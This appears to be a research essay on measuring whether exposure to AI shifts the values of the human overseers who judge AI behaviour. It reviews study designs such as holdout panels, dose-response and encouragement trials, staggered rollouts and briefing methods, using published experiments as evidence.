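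Checking the answers themselves is less useful. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, conclude that researchers can't yet reliably tell genuine written answers from AI-assisted ones. Records of copying and pasting help, but people also copy text for innocent reasons. In one study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants showed behaviour that might indicate AI use, a figure best read as an upper limit. A rating from 0 to 10 has no wording to examine, which is a serious gap because about half of the AI-assisted tasks that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers.

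Asking for answers without AI may at least stop some AI agents from completing a survey. Xu and Malkin told three agents to complete theirs. When the survey included such a request, Anthropic's and Google's agents each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30.

The developer needs to know how much AI its holdout group uses, but members who would lose their pay or their place for breaking the rules have a reason to hide it. Paying them to keep an accurate log, whatever it contains, would probably produce better information than paying them to abstain. The logs could also cover AI summaries and conversations with friends who use chatbots, although members can only report the exposure they notice.

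### Would remote or religious communities do better?

People in a village without a good internet connection, or in a religious community that restricts internet use, have neighbours who also avoid AI, so they can pick up its influence from fewer people. No employer can provide this advantage. A shared rule may also last longer than a promise to an employer, because friends and family follow it and would notice a breach. For both reasons, *s* should be lower in these communities than among holdout members scattered through a city.

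The comparison would no longer be fair, because nobody can randomly assign people to grow up in a strict religious community. The parallel-trends assumption would probably fail too, because a community that avoids much modern technology is likely to respond differently to the news, to economic change and to its own young people. If its members' views on honesty stayed the same for five years while the overseers' views shifted, AI would be only one of many possible explanations.

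A single community also provides much less information than its size suggests, because its members influence one another. Suppose 240 people from one village joined the holdout, and the changes in their values had a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example of teams. Their average would be about as precise as that of 19 unrelated people. A developer would do better to recruit a few members from each of many communities, but those communities would need to have little contact with one another and be willing to answer yearly questions for an AI company.

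Remote places may also stop being isolated from AI during the study. A better internet connection would bring AI to most of the holdout at once, and the gap might then shrink for reasons unrelated to the overseers.

A residential programme could combine some of the protection of a community with random assignment. The developer would recruit people willing to live in either of two similar residences and assign them by lot. Both groups would do similar work, follow the same daily routine and have equally limited contact with outsiders, but only one residence would have AI. If the exposed panel stayed at home instead, the comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effect of seclusion. The developer could also use several pairs of residences to avoid mistaking the habits of one household for the effect of AI.

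Few people would accept such a life for five years, and some refuse to work without AI at all. A three-month stay is more realistic and would shield the holdout from most second-hand influence while it lasted. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish adjusting to extra adverts. If overseers' values change as slowly, the stay would end before most of the drift had appeared.

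## How can drift be traced to AI when exposure only varies by degree?

A developer that can't find people without AI exposure can still vary how much AI people encounter, then check whether their values change by different amounts. It can assign overseers different amounts of AI work, encourage a random half of them to use AI more, or give a new tool to some teams before others. These methods measure the effect of more AI compared with less, which may be much smaller than the effect of AI compared with none. Most of them also need far more people than a clean holdout would.

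### Assigning different amounts of AI

In a graded-exposure study, the developer randomly assigns overseers to do 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their cases with an AI assistant and the rest alone. A year later, it plots each group's change in values against its share of AI-assisted cases, which gives a dose-response curve. Suppose the groups' ratings have risen by 0.14, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26 SD. The rise is 0.04 SD larger for each additional 20 percentage points of AI-assisted cases, so going from none to all would add 0.20 SD if the line stayed straight.

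Extending the same line back to zero gives a rise of 0.10 SD for people who do no AI-assisted work. That figure combines the effects of ageing, the news and whatever AI these people encounter outside work, which the study can't separate.

The developer has to assign the doses, because people who choose a high dose differ from those who choose a low one. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, for example, people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings to make its argument were no more persuaded than others. Perhaps hearing the argument more often had no effect, or perhaps people who often discuss money and work also hold firmer views on basic income, which would hide the effect of a larger dose.

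*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment on graded exposure, though it studied ideas instead of values. In it, 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, they ranked six example ideas. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of these came from ChatGPT, with or without a label. Participants read the AI's ideas but never talked to it, so the experiment varied the kind of indirect exposure that holdout members find hardest to avoid.

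The other examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so people in the condition without AI read ideas by others who had also seen only human examples. AI's influence could build up from person to person in some chains, while AI examples stayed out of the others. A developer could do the same by letting overseers consult past decisions only from colleagues with the same level of AI exposure.

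The separation was incomplete, though, because each participant did up to five rounds, with a different object and a different condition each time. Someone could read many AI ideas about shoes and then contribute an idea about tyres to the chain without AI. This probably matters little for brainstorming, but in a study of values it would carry AI's influence into the comparison group, so each overseer would have to stay at one level of exposure.

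Seeing AI examples made no detectable difference to how creative people's ideas were, but seeing many of them made the ideas more varied. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference from the condition without AI, variety increased by 0.31 with many labelled examples and 0.26 with many unlabelled ones. With only a few examples, it increased by 0.11 when they were unlabelled and showed no clear increase when they were labelled. A study that showed people only a few AI examples could easily have concluded that AI ideas have little effect.

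A larger dose doesn't always have a larger effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the character of the AI instead of the amount of contact. They made five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People became most attached to a moderately friendly version, but their belief that AI systems are actually conscious rose steadily with the model's friendliness. Overseers' views on honesty and on fairness might also change with exposure in different ways, so the developer would have to plot each value separately.

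Dose also depends on how long exposure lasts. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 people talked to one of the five versions only once, and a month later the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to their belief in AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so comparing the experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each one. The comparison still suggests that a dose-response study lasting one afternoon could miss effects that depend on repetition.

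### Why the curve can't safely reach zero

Researchers who study only people with substantial exposure have to guess what happens at lower levels. Suppose AI help with the first 7% of cases produces half of the full effect, help with the next 7% produces half of what remains, and so on. If the full effect is 0.20 SD, an overseer who has help with a quarter of cases already shows about 0.18 SD. A study comparing overseers who have help with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of cases would find almost no difference between the groups. A straight line fitted to the results would put the full effect at about 0.02 SD, a tenth of its true size. The researchers would have no warning of this error, because the line would look much the same if AI had no effect.

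The opposite error is also possible. Suppose AI has no effect until it helps with half of an overseer's cases, after which the effect rises evenly to 0.20 SD. Groups at 60%, 80% and 100% would then show effects of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 SD. Extending a line through these points back to zero exposure would give an estimated total effect of 0.40 SD, twice the true one.

The developer can reduce this risk by including a group with no AI-assisted cases and another with very few. But people who don't use AI at work still encounter it elsewhere, so the first group's exposure isn't zero. When Akbulut and colleagues allowed for how often participants in their five-day advice trial used AI in general, their main results held. Outside use therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison between groups, but it still means the trial's lowest dose was above zero.

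Finding the shape of the curve also takes more people. Under the assumptions used for the two panels, detecting a 0.20 SD difference between people with no assisted cases and people with only assisted cases takes 472 people, half in each group. If the developer spreads people evenly over five doses from 0% to 100% of cases assisted, it needs about 940, because those in the middle add less information about the slope. If the five doses run only from 20% to 80%, it needs about 2,600.

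Comparing overseers who have different kinds of AI contact avoids the need to define zero exposure. If the developer randomly assigns overseers to assistants from different companies and the groups' values then diverge, the assistants must be responsible. But this comparison can't detect an influence that the assistants share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, assistants from three companies all shifted priorities in the same direction by similar amounts, so comparing the assistants would have missed most of the effect.

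### Encouraging some people to use AI

Overseers may not keep to an assigned dose of AI use, especially at home. The developer can instead use randomized encouragement, which nudges a random half of them towards using AI. The developer might offer that half a free subscription, or set their work tool to show AI suggestions automatically while the other half have to click to see them. It then compares everyone it encouraged, including those who ignored the nudge, with everyone it didn't.

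Suppose 50% of overseers use AI without encouragement and 75% use it with encouragement. If the nudge never puts anyone off, half of all overseers would use AI either way and a quarter would refuse either way. The remaining quarter, whom researchers call compliers, use AI only when encouraged. Random assignment puts a similar mix of people in both groups. Those who would use AI anyway, or refuse anyway, behave the same in both, so any difference in judgments must come from the compliers. The effect on them is therefore:

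effect on compliers = gap in judgments ÷ gap in use

If the two groups' judgments differ by 0.05 SD, the effect on compliers is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.20 SD.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. One, the exclusion restriction, is that encouragement changes judgments only by changing AI use. A training session that praised AI as wise and fair could violate it, because someone might attend, never use AI and still judge cases differently afterwards. If the session alone raised everyone's ratings by 0.02 SD, the gap in judgments would be 0.07 SD and the estimated effect 0.28 SD, since dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error by four.

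Access to AI can have the same problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, notes that an assistant might affect agents even when they don't use its suggestions. In the autocomplete experiments, even people who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's position. The developer should therefore count a suggested rating as used once an overseer has seen it, even if they reject it.

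The other assumption, monotonicity, is that encouragement doesn't make anyone use AI less. Reminders might annoy some overseers into stopping. Suppose encouragement leads 30% to start using AI and 5% to stop, leaving the gap in use at 25 points. If AI moves the starters' judgments by 0.20 SD and would have moved the stoppers' by 0.40 SD, the gap in judgments is only 0.04 SD. The formula then gives 0.16 SD, less than the true effect on either group. The developer can't check monotonicity directly, because nobody can observe the same person with and without encouragement at the same time.

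#### What trials of AI access have achieved

The trial by Contractor and Reyes shows how well the method can work in a controlled setting. Allowing students to use AI raised use by 67.9 percentage points and test scores by 0.25 SD. Dividing the score gain by the rise in use gives an effect of about 0.37 SD on students who used AI because they were allowed to. Self-reported use rose by only 59.9 points, which would make the effect about 0.42 SD, so the estimate depends partly on how researchers measure use.

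The same trial gives a reason to supervise overseers' yearly tests. Students who had been allowed to use AI while learning were more likely to break the ban on it in the test that followed, which applied to everyone. If exposed overseers did the same, their answers would contain more of an AI's judgment than the comparison group's.

Use is less regular in ordinary workplaces. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Those workers used it in 41% of weeks on average, and one in ten never used it. Some people in the comparison group obtained licences anyway. Workers assigned to receive Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email.

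Dillon and colleagues then estimated the effect of regular use, defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and got 3.6 hours. If they had counted anyone who used it at least once, which more than 90% did, they would have got a figure close to the original 1.3. The higher estimate is correct only if occasional use saved no time, because the formula adds any time that occasional users saved to the regular users' savings. A developer could make the same mistake by counting only heavy AI users as exposed. It would do better to record how much AI each overseer uses and estimate the effect of each additional hour.

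People may also ignore a tool altogether. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare trial, only 17.1% of the patients with access to a chatbot used it. The estimated effects on those who did were about five times as large as the differences between the groups.

Dividing an effect by the gap in use enlarges its margin of error by the same factor, so the evidence gets no stronger. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 points and moved opinions by 0.034 SD. The estimated effect on compliers was twice as large, at 0.068 SD, but so was the margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.136.

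A study in which encouragement changes the behaviour of only a quarter of overseers needs 16 times as many people as one in which it changes everyone's, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The table applies the gaps in use from these trials to a study of overseers. It assumes an effect of 0.20 SD on compliers, a correlation of 0.7 between tests and no dropouts.

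| Gap in use between the groups | Example | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | A perfect holdout | 236 |
| 68 points | Contractor and Reyes | about 510 |
| 51 points | Velez and colleagues | about 900 |
| 25 points | Use rises from 50% to 75% | about 3,764 |
| 17 points | *Directional AI Advice* | about 8,040 |

Even a large trial would measure the effect only on compliers. Overseers who use AI constantly and would do so without encouragement may have drifted the most, but the method provides no information about them. Compliers will also become rarer as AI spreads. If 95% of overseers already used AI, encouragement could raise use by at most five percentage points, and the developer would need about 94,000 people in each group.

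#### Encouraging people to stop

Once almost everyone uses AI, the developer can nudge people to stop using it instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Zhao and colleagues expect such trials to become more necessary as non-users become scarce.

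Their trial also shows how payment can complicate the comparison. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, while those in the one-day group could earn $5.71. About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The larger payment could also have affected people's answers directly, which would break the exclusion restriction.

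Stopping AI use may not undo its effects, which is a harder problem for a study of drift. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day group, but people can start seeing more of their friends within days. Value drift is lasting by definition, so two weeks without AI might not reverse it. If overseers' values stayed the same during a break, that could mean AI had never changed them or had changed them permanently. To learn about lasting effects, the developer would have to keep encouraging people to use less AI for a year or more and measure how much further drift they avoid.

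Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who spent more time on it each day. If drift follows the same pattern, asking overseers only about their current hours of use would miss the more important measure, which is how long they have been using AI.

### When a technology reaches some places first

New media have often reached some places before others, so researchers can use the late places as temporary holdouts. Nobody has to give anything up, and whole communities still lack the technology, which limits spillover.

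The closest precedent for a study of values comes from India. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) compared women's answers to yearly interviews in 180 villages between 2001 and 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of the villages in those years, bringing popular dramas about city families in which women had jobs and controlled money. Women in those villages then became less likely to say that violence against women was acceptable or to prefer sons. They also reported more freedom to make decisions and to go out without permission.

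Between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban attitudes disappeared within two years of cable's arrival. The average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned. Many people would welcome the direction in which these values changed.

Small businesses set up satellite dishes where enough people could pay, so the 21 villages were not a random selection. Cable was more common in richer and more densely populated villages, whose attitudes might have been changing anyway. Jensen and Oster found that changes in attitude between the first two rounds did not predict which villages would get cable before the third. That is reassuring, but with so few villages the check could have missed an existing trend.

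Television might also have taught women which answers would please an interviewer. Jensen and Oster acknowledge this, but point out that girls' school enrollment also rose and women's fertility fell, and that these outcomes are harder to misreport. A developer could make a similar check by comparing overseers' test answers with the decisions they make in their work.

Facebook's early spread provides a second precedent. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the dates when Facebook reached 775 American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students could join only with an email address from a college that had access, so the site usually spread quickly through a whole campus. Using 17 rounds of a national student health survey, they estimate that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The effect grew the longer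 students had been exposed.

This estimate includes effects on students whose friends used Facebook, whether or not they used it much themselves. Braghieri and colleagues contrast it with experiments that pay individuals to use social media less while the people around them keep using it. But more selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier, so the researchers still had to assume parallel trends, meaning that outcomes at different colleges would have changed similarly without Facebook.

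#### Staggering a new tool

A developer could avoid that assumption by giving teams a new AI assistant in random order. If it divided 40 teams into four batches and gave the assistant to one batch every six months, the last batch would wait 18 months, long enough to detect a change as slow as the one among Pandora's listeners. Since the waiting teams would already have some contact with AI, the comparison would measure only the added effect of the new assistant.

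The developer should compare each batch of teams only with teams that are still waiting for the assistant. Suppose the assistant moves a team's values by 0.10 SD in the first six months and by another 0.05 SD in the next six. When the second batch receives it, the first batch's values are still moving, even though its tools have not changed recently. Subtracting the first batch's 0.05 SD from the second batch's 0.10 SD would halve the estimated effect. Braghieri and colleagues addressed this problem by checking their result with several other methods of analysis.

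#### School bans

Most people with an internet connection could try ChatGPT soon after its release, so general chatbots did not spread gradually from place to place. Bans can now create differences in exposure between places. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the moratorium in Los Angeles covers all students.

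New York's rule offers the more interesting comparison because the ban stops applying to students when they start high school. Researchers could measure how students' values change during that transition and subtract the change among students starting high school in cities without a ban. This would remove the ordinary effects of starting high school, but not the effects of anything else specific to New York.

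The bans apply to school, and many students have AI at home. If a ban reduced the share of students using AI by only ten percentage points, detecting an effect of 0.20 SD would take about 23,500 students in each group, even before allowing for how classmates influence one another. Large districts have that many students, but with only two districts, a local event could explain any difference. Researchers would also need a survey of students' values from before September 2026. Even a clear result would concern children, whose values may respond to AI differently from those of adult overseers.

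A long-running survey could supply such measurements for future bans. AIR's *The AI Century Study* is a planned 100-year study of American children growing up with AI, and their families, in communities with very different access to technology. It is observational, so AIR will record people's exposure to AI without trying to change it. Families that introduce their children to AI early probably differ from others in income, education and attitudes, so a link between AI use and values would not show that AI was the cause. But if a future ban or new tool reached some of the communities first, the study could provide survey answers from before and after the change. It can't provide an unexposed baseline, because it starts with children who have never known a world without AI.

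### Measuring spillover within teams

In most of these designs, influence between colleagues distorts the result. A two-level design measures that influence by drawing lots twice. The developer first randomly assigns each team a share of AI users, such as none, a quarter or three-quarters, and then randomly chooses which members will use AI. Non-users in different teams are then alike on average, except in how many of their teammates use AI. Suppose their values change as follows:

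| Share of the team using AI | Change among users | Change among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 SD |
| A quarter | 0.30 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Three-quarters | 0.30 SD | 0.20 SD |

In teams where three-quarters use AI, users changed by 0.20 SD more than people in teams without AI, and their non-using teammates changed by 0.10 SD more. Half of the effect had therefore reached the non-users. A developer that studied only these teams would see a gap of just 0.10 SD between users and non-users and take it as the effect of AI. In teams where a quarter use AI, only 15% of the effect had reached the non-users. These shares estimate *s*, which the developer needs to correct a measured gap. They cover only spillover between teammates, because influence from friends, the news or other teams also reaches the teams without AI.

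Studies that assign whole teams to conditions need many teams. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on AI and creative teamwork, planned for 150 teams of three students in five conditions. With 30 teams per condition, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.74 SD or more between any two conditions. Detecting a difference of 0.20 SD as reliably would take about 410 teams, or more than 1,200 people, in each condition. Testing people before and after would reduce that number. But a developer studying spillover also needs non-users to measure, and the teams with the most AI users have the fewest. A team of eight in which three-quarters use AI has only two non-users.

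The Copilot trial came close to a two-level design. Dillon et al. checked whether the tool affected workers differently when more of their close colleagues used it, and found no significant differences. But the trial didn't randomize the share of close colleagues with Copilot, and even in the group with more users, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The trial therefore couldn't show what happens when most of a team uses AI. It also measured working habits, such as time spent on email, which a colleague's use of AI may affect less than it affects opinions.

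### Influence that reaches everyone

Like a holdout, all these methods miss any influence that reaches every group equally. Braghieri and colleagues count it as a strength that their method removes changes common to all students, because this keeps them from attributing the effects of a recession to Facebook. With AI, the common change may be part of what the developer wants to measure.

Suppose AI has moved everyone's values by 0.30 SD through news, entertainment, conversation and institutions, and regular work with AI has moved overseers by another 0.05 SD. A graded-exposure study, an encouragement trial and a staggered introduction would all produce estimates of about 0.05 SD. A two-level design would also capture spillover between teammates, but it would miss the 0.30 SD shift because that shift also reached the teams without AI. The developer would conclude that its overseers had hardly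 drifted, although AI had moved them seven times as far as the 0.05 SD estimate. Recruiting more people would make that estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the shift that everyone shared.

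## Can people kept away from AI judge work that depends on it?

People who avoid AI can judge many cases as well as anyone else. They don't need experience with chatbots to decide, for example, whether a family may hide a grim diagnosis from an elderly father. But overseers also have to judge cases about AI itself. The less holdout members know about AI, the cleaner a baseline they provide, but the less they understand of what they are judging, and anything the developer does to help them understand also exposes them to AI.

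The problem is smaller than it looks, because exposed overseers still make the decisions. Holdout members only have to understand the test cases well enough for their ratings to reflect their values. They don't have to find the flaw in a long program or work out whether an agent's actions are safe. A developer could also leave AI out of the test cases, but might then miss some of the most important changes, such as an overseer coming to trust AI with bigger decisions or to believe that people can wrong it.

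### Briefing a judge about an AI companion

Suppose an 81-year-old widower has talked to an AI companion every evening for three years. His children think it keeps him away from other people, and they ask the company to delete the companion's entire memory of him. The company's AI support agent drafts a reply agreeing, and both panels rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable it would be to comply.

Most exposed overseers would know roughly what this means. A holdout member who has avoided AI for years would need an explanation, and each part of that explanation could influence their answer.

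| What the judge needs to know | How the developer could explain it | How the explanation could influence the judge |
|---|---|---|
| What a companion is | A one-page description | Comparing it to a diary, a pet or a friend suggests different answers |
| What its memory is | An account of how the program stores notes about the man and rereads them before each conversation | "Memories" suggests a mind, while "notes" suggests a filing cabinet |
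| What the man would lose | Accounts by people who have lost a companion | The judge may absorb the feelings of heavy AI users |
| Whether the companion is harming him | Transcripts of their conversations | The judge reads AI text, perhaps a lot of it |
| Whether the companion has interests of its own | A summary of the debate about AI consciousness | Contact with AI may already have shaped the opinions in the summary |

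The last row is especially difficult because a summary by exposed experts might pass on the change that the holdout should help to detect. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked regularly to friendlier versions of a model became more inclined to think that AI is conscious.

Letting the judge try a companion would probably teach her the most, but in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, five minutes with a chatbot shifted moral ratings. Reading transcripts would also expose holdout members to AI. If ten cases in each yearly test each came with a 1,500-word transcript, members would read 75,000 words of conversation with AI in five years, about the length of a novel.

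Telling the judge nothing wouldn't keep her neutral either. She would rely on films, old news or the software she remembers, and might think that deleting the memories is like clearing a browser's history.

### What people lose by staying away

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their political polarization fell by 0.16 SD relative to people who kept using it, and their news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. Part of the drop in polarization may have come from the drop in knowledge, since someone who has missed a month of political arguments has less to hold strong opinions about.

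People who went without Facebook also used it less and valued it less afterwards. If abstaining from AI has a similar effect, holdout members might come to think less of AI companions and more readily approve of deleting one. The gap between the panels would then partly reflect the effect of abstaining, as well as the effect of AI.

People who don't use AI may also be unable to recognise its work. Suppose the widower sends the company an eloquent letter asking it to leave his companion alone. An overseer experienced with AI might suspect that the companion wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to pick out the AI-written articles in a set. Four of them never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also attributed about 52% of the human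 articles to AI, so they were close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The other five, who often used AI for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles and rarely attributed a human article to AI.

Nine people is a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the frequent users because they resembled one who had already done very well. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no link between how often people used language models and how well they recognised AI text. The results may differ because its participants reported their use in general rather than their use for writing.

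A short course might not make up for missing experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research on GPT-3, an early language model, in which training raised people's accuracy to only about 55%. Experience also goes out of date. One of Russell's frequent users caught at least 87% of the articles by two earlier models but only 17% of those by the newer o1-Pro. A briefing written at the start of a five-year study could become misleading well before the end.

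### What people lose by using AI

People who rely on AI can lose some of their own skill, so exposed overseers aren't necessarily the more competent panel. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help find growths in the bowel. Before then, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After the centres introduced AI, the figure for colonoscopies done without it was 145 of 648 (22.4%).

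With these numbers, the true fall could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats before-and-after results like this as a reason for further research, since something other than AI may have changed between the two periods.

Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before the AI period and 30.0% after it. The Norwegians had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures when they did the unaided ones. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using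 AI. Their trial could have missed a modest lasting loss, because some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the final phase. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden one.

Performance can also drop within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then took it away. In their second, better-controlled experiment, those people solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had AI. People who had asked the assistant for answers instead of hints did worst, though they had chosen to use it that way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues,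 in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who had it did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it.

Both panels take the yearly test without AI, so exposed overseers, who usually have help, may read a case less carefully or settle on a rating sooner. That could look like a change in their values. The developer could record how long people spend on each case and ask about a detail buried in the file. If the Norwegian result applies to overseers, testing the exposed panel after a long break from AI should also reduce the problem.

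The World Economic Forum's article recommends that people who oversee AI regularly practise without it, as pilots fly without autopilot. Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people's accuracy at checking facts without AI rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two waves of experiments, although some of them had practised with AI help in the meantime.

### Does checking an AI's answer make people better judges?

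In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could judge an AI's answers to difficult questions if they had time to check them. They recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

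People with GPT-4's list chose the correct answer 73% of the time and people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong, but their research still made them more confident in the wrong answers. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as support. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points on its lists would have helped a non-expert find the error.

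The same paper reinterprets an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a model together outperformed either alone. The result seemed to show that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it, but Recchia and colleagues found that on factual questions, longer conversations were less likely to end in a correct answer. Perhaps people gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That raises accuracy as long as the model is usually right, but leaves the model unchecked on questions people can't answer themselves.

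Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on non-experts with an old model, and they caution that one can infer little from their results about more elaborate forms of oversight. Still, the results give reason to worry about judges who use AI. An overseer who sees an AI's verdict on the companion case before forming her own may research the matter conscientiously and only become more confident in the AI's view. Because the case has no agreed answer, nobody could catch her mistake by checking her verdict against the truth. Knowing more about AI may not protect her. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI.

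A holdout member could make the same mistake if her briefing included the AI's verdict, so the format of the briefing matters. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes a preliminary experiment in which half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before chatting with a model. By the end, these readers had typically multiplied their odds on the AI's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who hadn't read the arguments. The readers did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but showed no clear gain overall.

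*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, compared several ways of helping raters judge claims that the company's AI found hard to check. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quotations raised this to 73.3% and didn't reduce accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing them two opposing AI arguments neither raised nor lowered accuracy. For the companion case, these results favour giving judges documents, such as the family's letter and the company's deletion policy, without anyone's conclusion.

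### Do the panels disagree about values or facts?

Suppose that in both panels, people who know the deletion is permanent give it an average rating of 3 out of 10, and people who think the company could reverse it give it an average of 6. If 90% of the exposed panel but only 40% of the holdout know it is permanent, the exposed panel averages 3.3 and the holdout 4.8. The panels differ by 1.5 points even though their values are the same.

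The yearly test would reveal the problem if its factual items covered whether the company can restore the memories and whether the companion will still recognise the man. The holdout would score low on those items, and the developer would then have reason not to treat the 1.5 points as value drift.

Comparing only the people who answered correctly would undo the random assignment, because holdout members who know how companions work may be unusually curious or secretly using one. Giving the missing fact to a random half of each panel is safer, as with the patient survey in the care-home example.

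The exposed panel can be wrong too. An overseer who has used an AI companion for years may believe it thinks about her between conversations, even if the program does nothing until she writes. Correcting that belief might move her rating towards the holdout's.

Factual items work less well for testing knowledge that comes from experience. A holdout member can learn that deletion is permanent without knowing what it is like to lose a companion. If the panels still disagree when both know the relevant facts, the disagreement may come from their values or from differences in experience that no quiz can measure.

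### Ways to reduce the tradeoff

#### Supply the facts and ask only about values

The developer could tell holdout members that the man would probably grieve for months, that he hasn't agreed to the deletion and that his children hope he will see more of other people. The members would then judge only whether deletion is right. They wouldn't see transcripts or demonstrations, so they would stay relatively unexposed.

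But they no longer examine the evidence themselves. Somebody else, who probably works with AI, has decided which facts matter. If overseers had stopped caring much about privacy, they might leave out of their summary that the children had read the man's conversations, and the holdout couldn't object to something it didn't know about. One remedy is to let both panels ask for more information before they rate the case. Their questions would also show what each panel considers important.

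#### Have people write the briefings

Human writers can keep AI's wording out of a briefing, and possibly its choice of arguments. Two people who disagree could each write one side, which might reduce deference, as two-sided arguments did in the preliminary experiment. Writing this way takes longer, and the writers can't be entirely unexposed because they have to understand AI. They might also secretly use AI, as some ICML reviewers did, so the developer would need to supervise them.

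Both panels should read the same briefing, so that its influence mostly cancels out when the developer compares their answers. A very persuasive briefing could still lead both panels to the same answer and hide a real difference between them, so it should be as short as the case allows.

#### Turn new cases into older ones

Judges in the holdout group don't need to be told about AI to decide whether a family may burn an old man's letters, give away his dog or dismiss a carer he is fond of. Cases like these keep the group isolated, and people will still understand them in ten years.

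Translated cases leave out whatever is new about the AI companion, and the choice of comparison can determine the answer. Letters are the man's property, a dog can suffer, and a carer has rights of her own. Both panels might agree about all three cases and disagree only about which one a companion resembles. If contact with AI has made overseers more likely to think of a companion as a carer, their answers to the translated cases would not show it. The developer could give both panels a short description of the companion and ask which case is closest, though this would slightly expose the holdout panel to AI.

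#### Isolate judges only in the area they assess

People who judge cases about AI companions could avoid using AI for companionship or personal advice but still use it to write code or translate documents. Many more people would accept this than would give up AI entirely, and they would keep some general knowledge of what AI can do.

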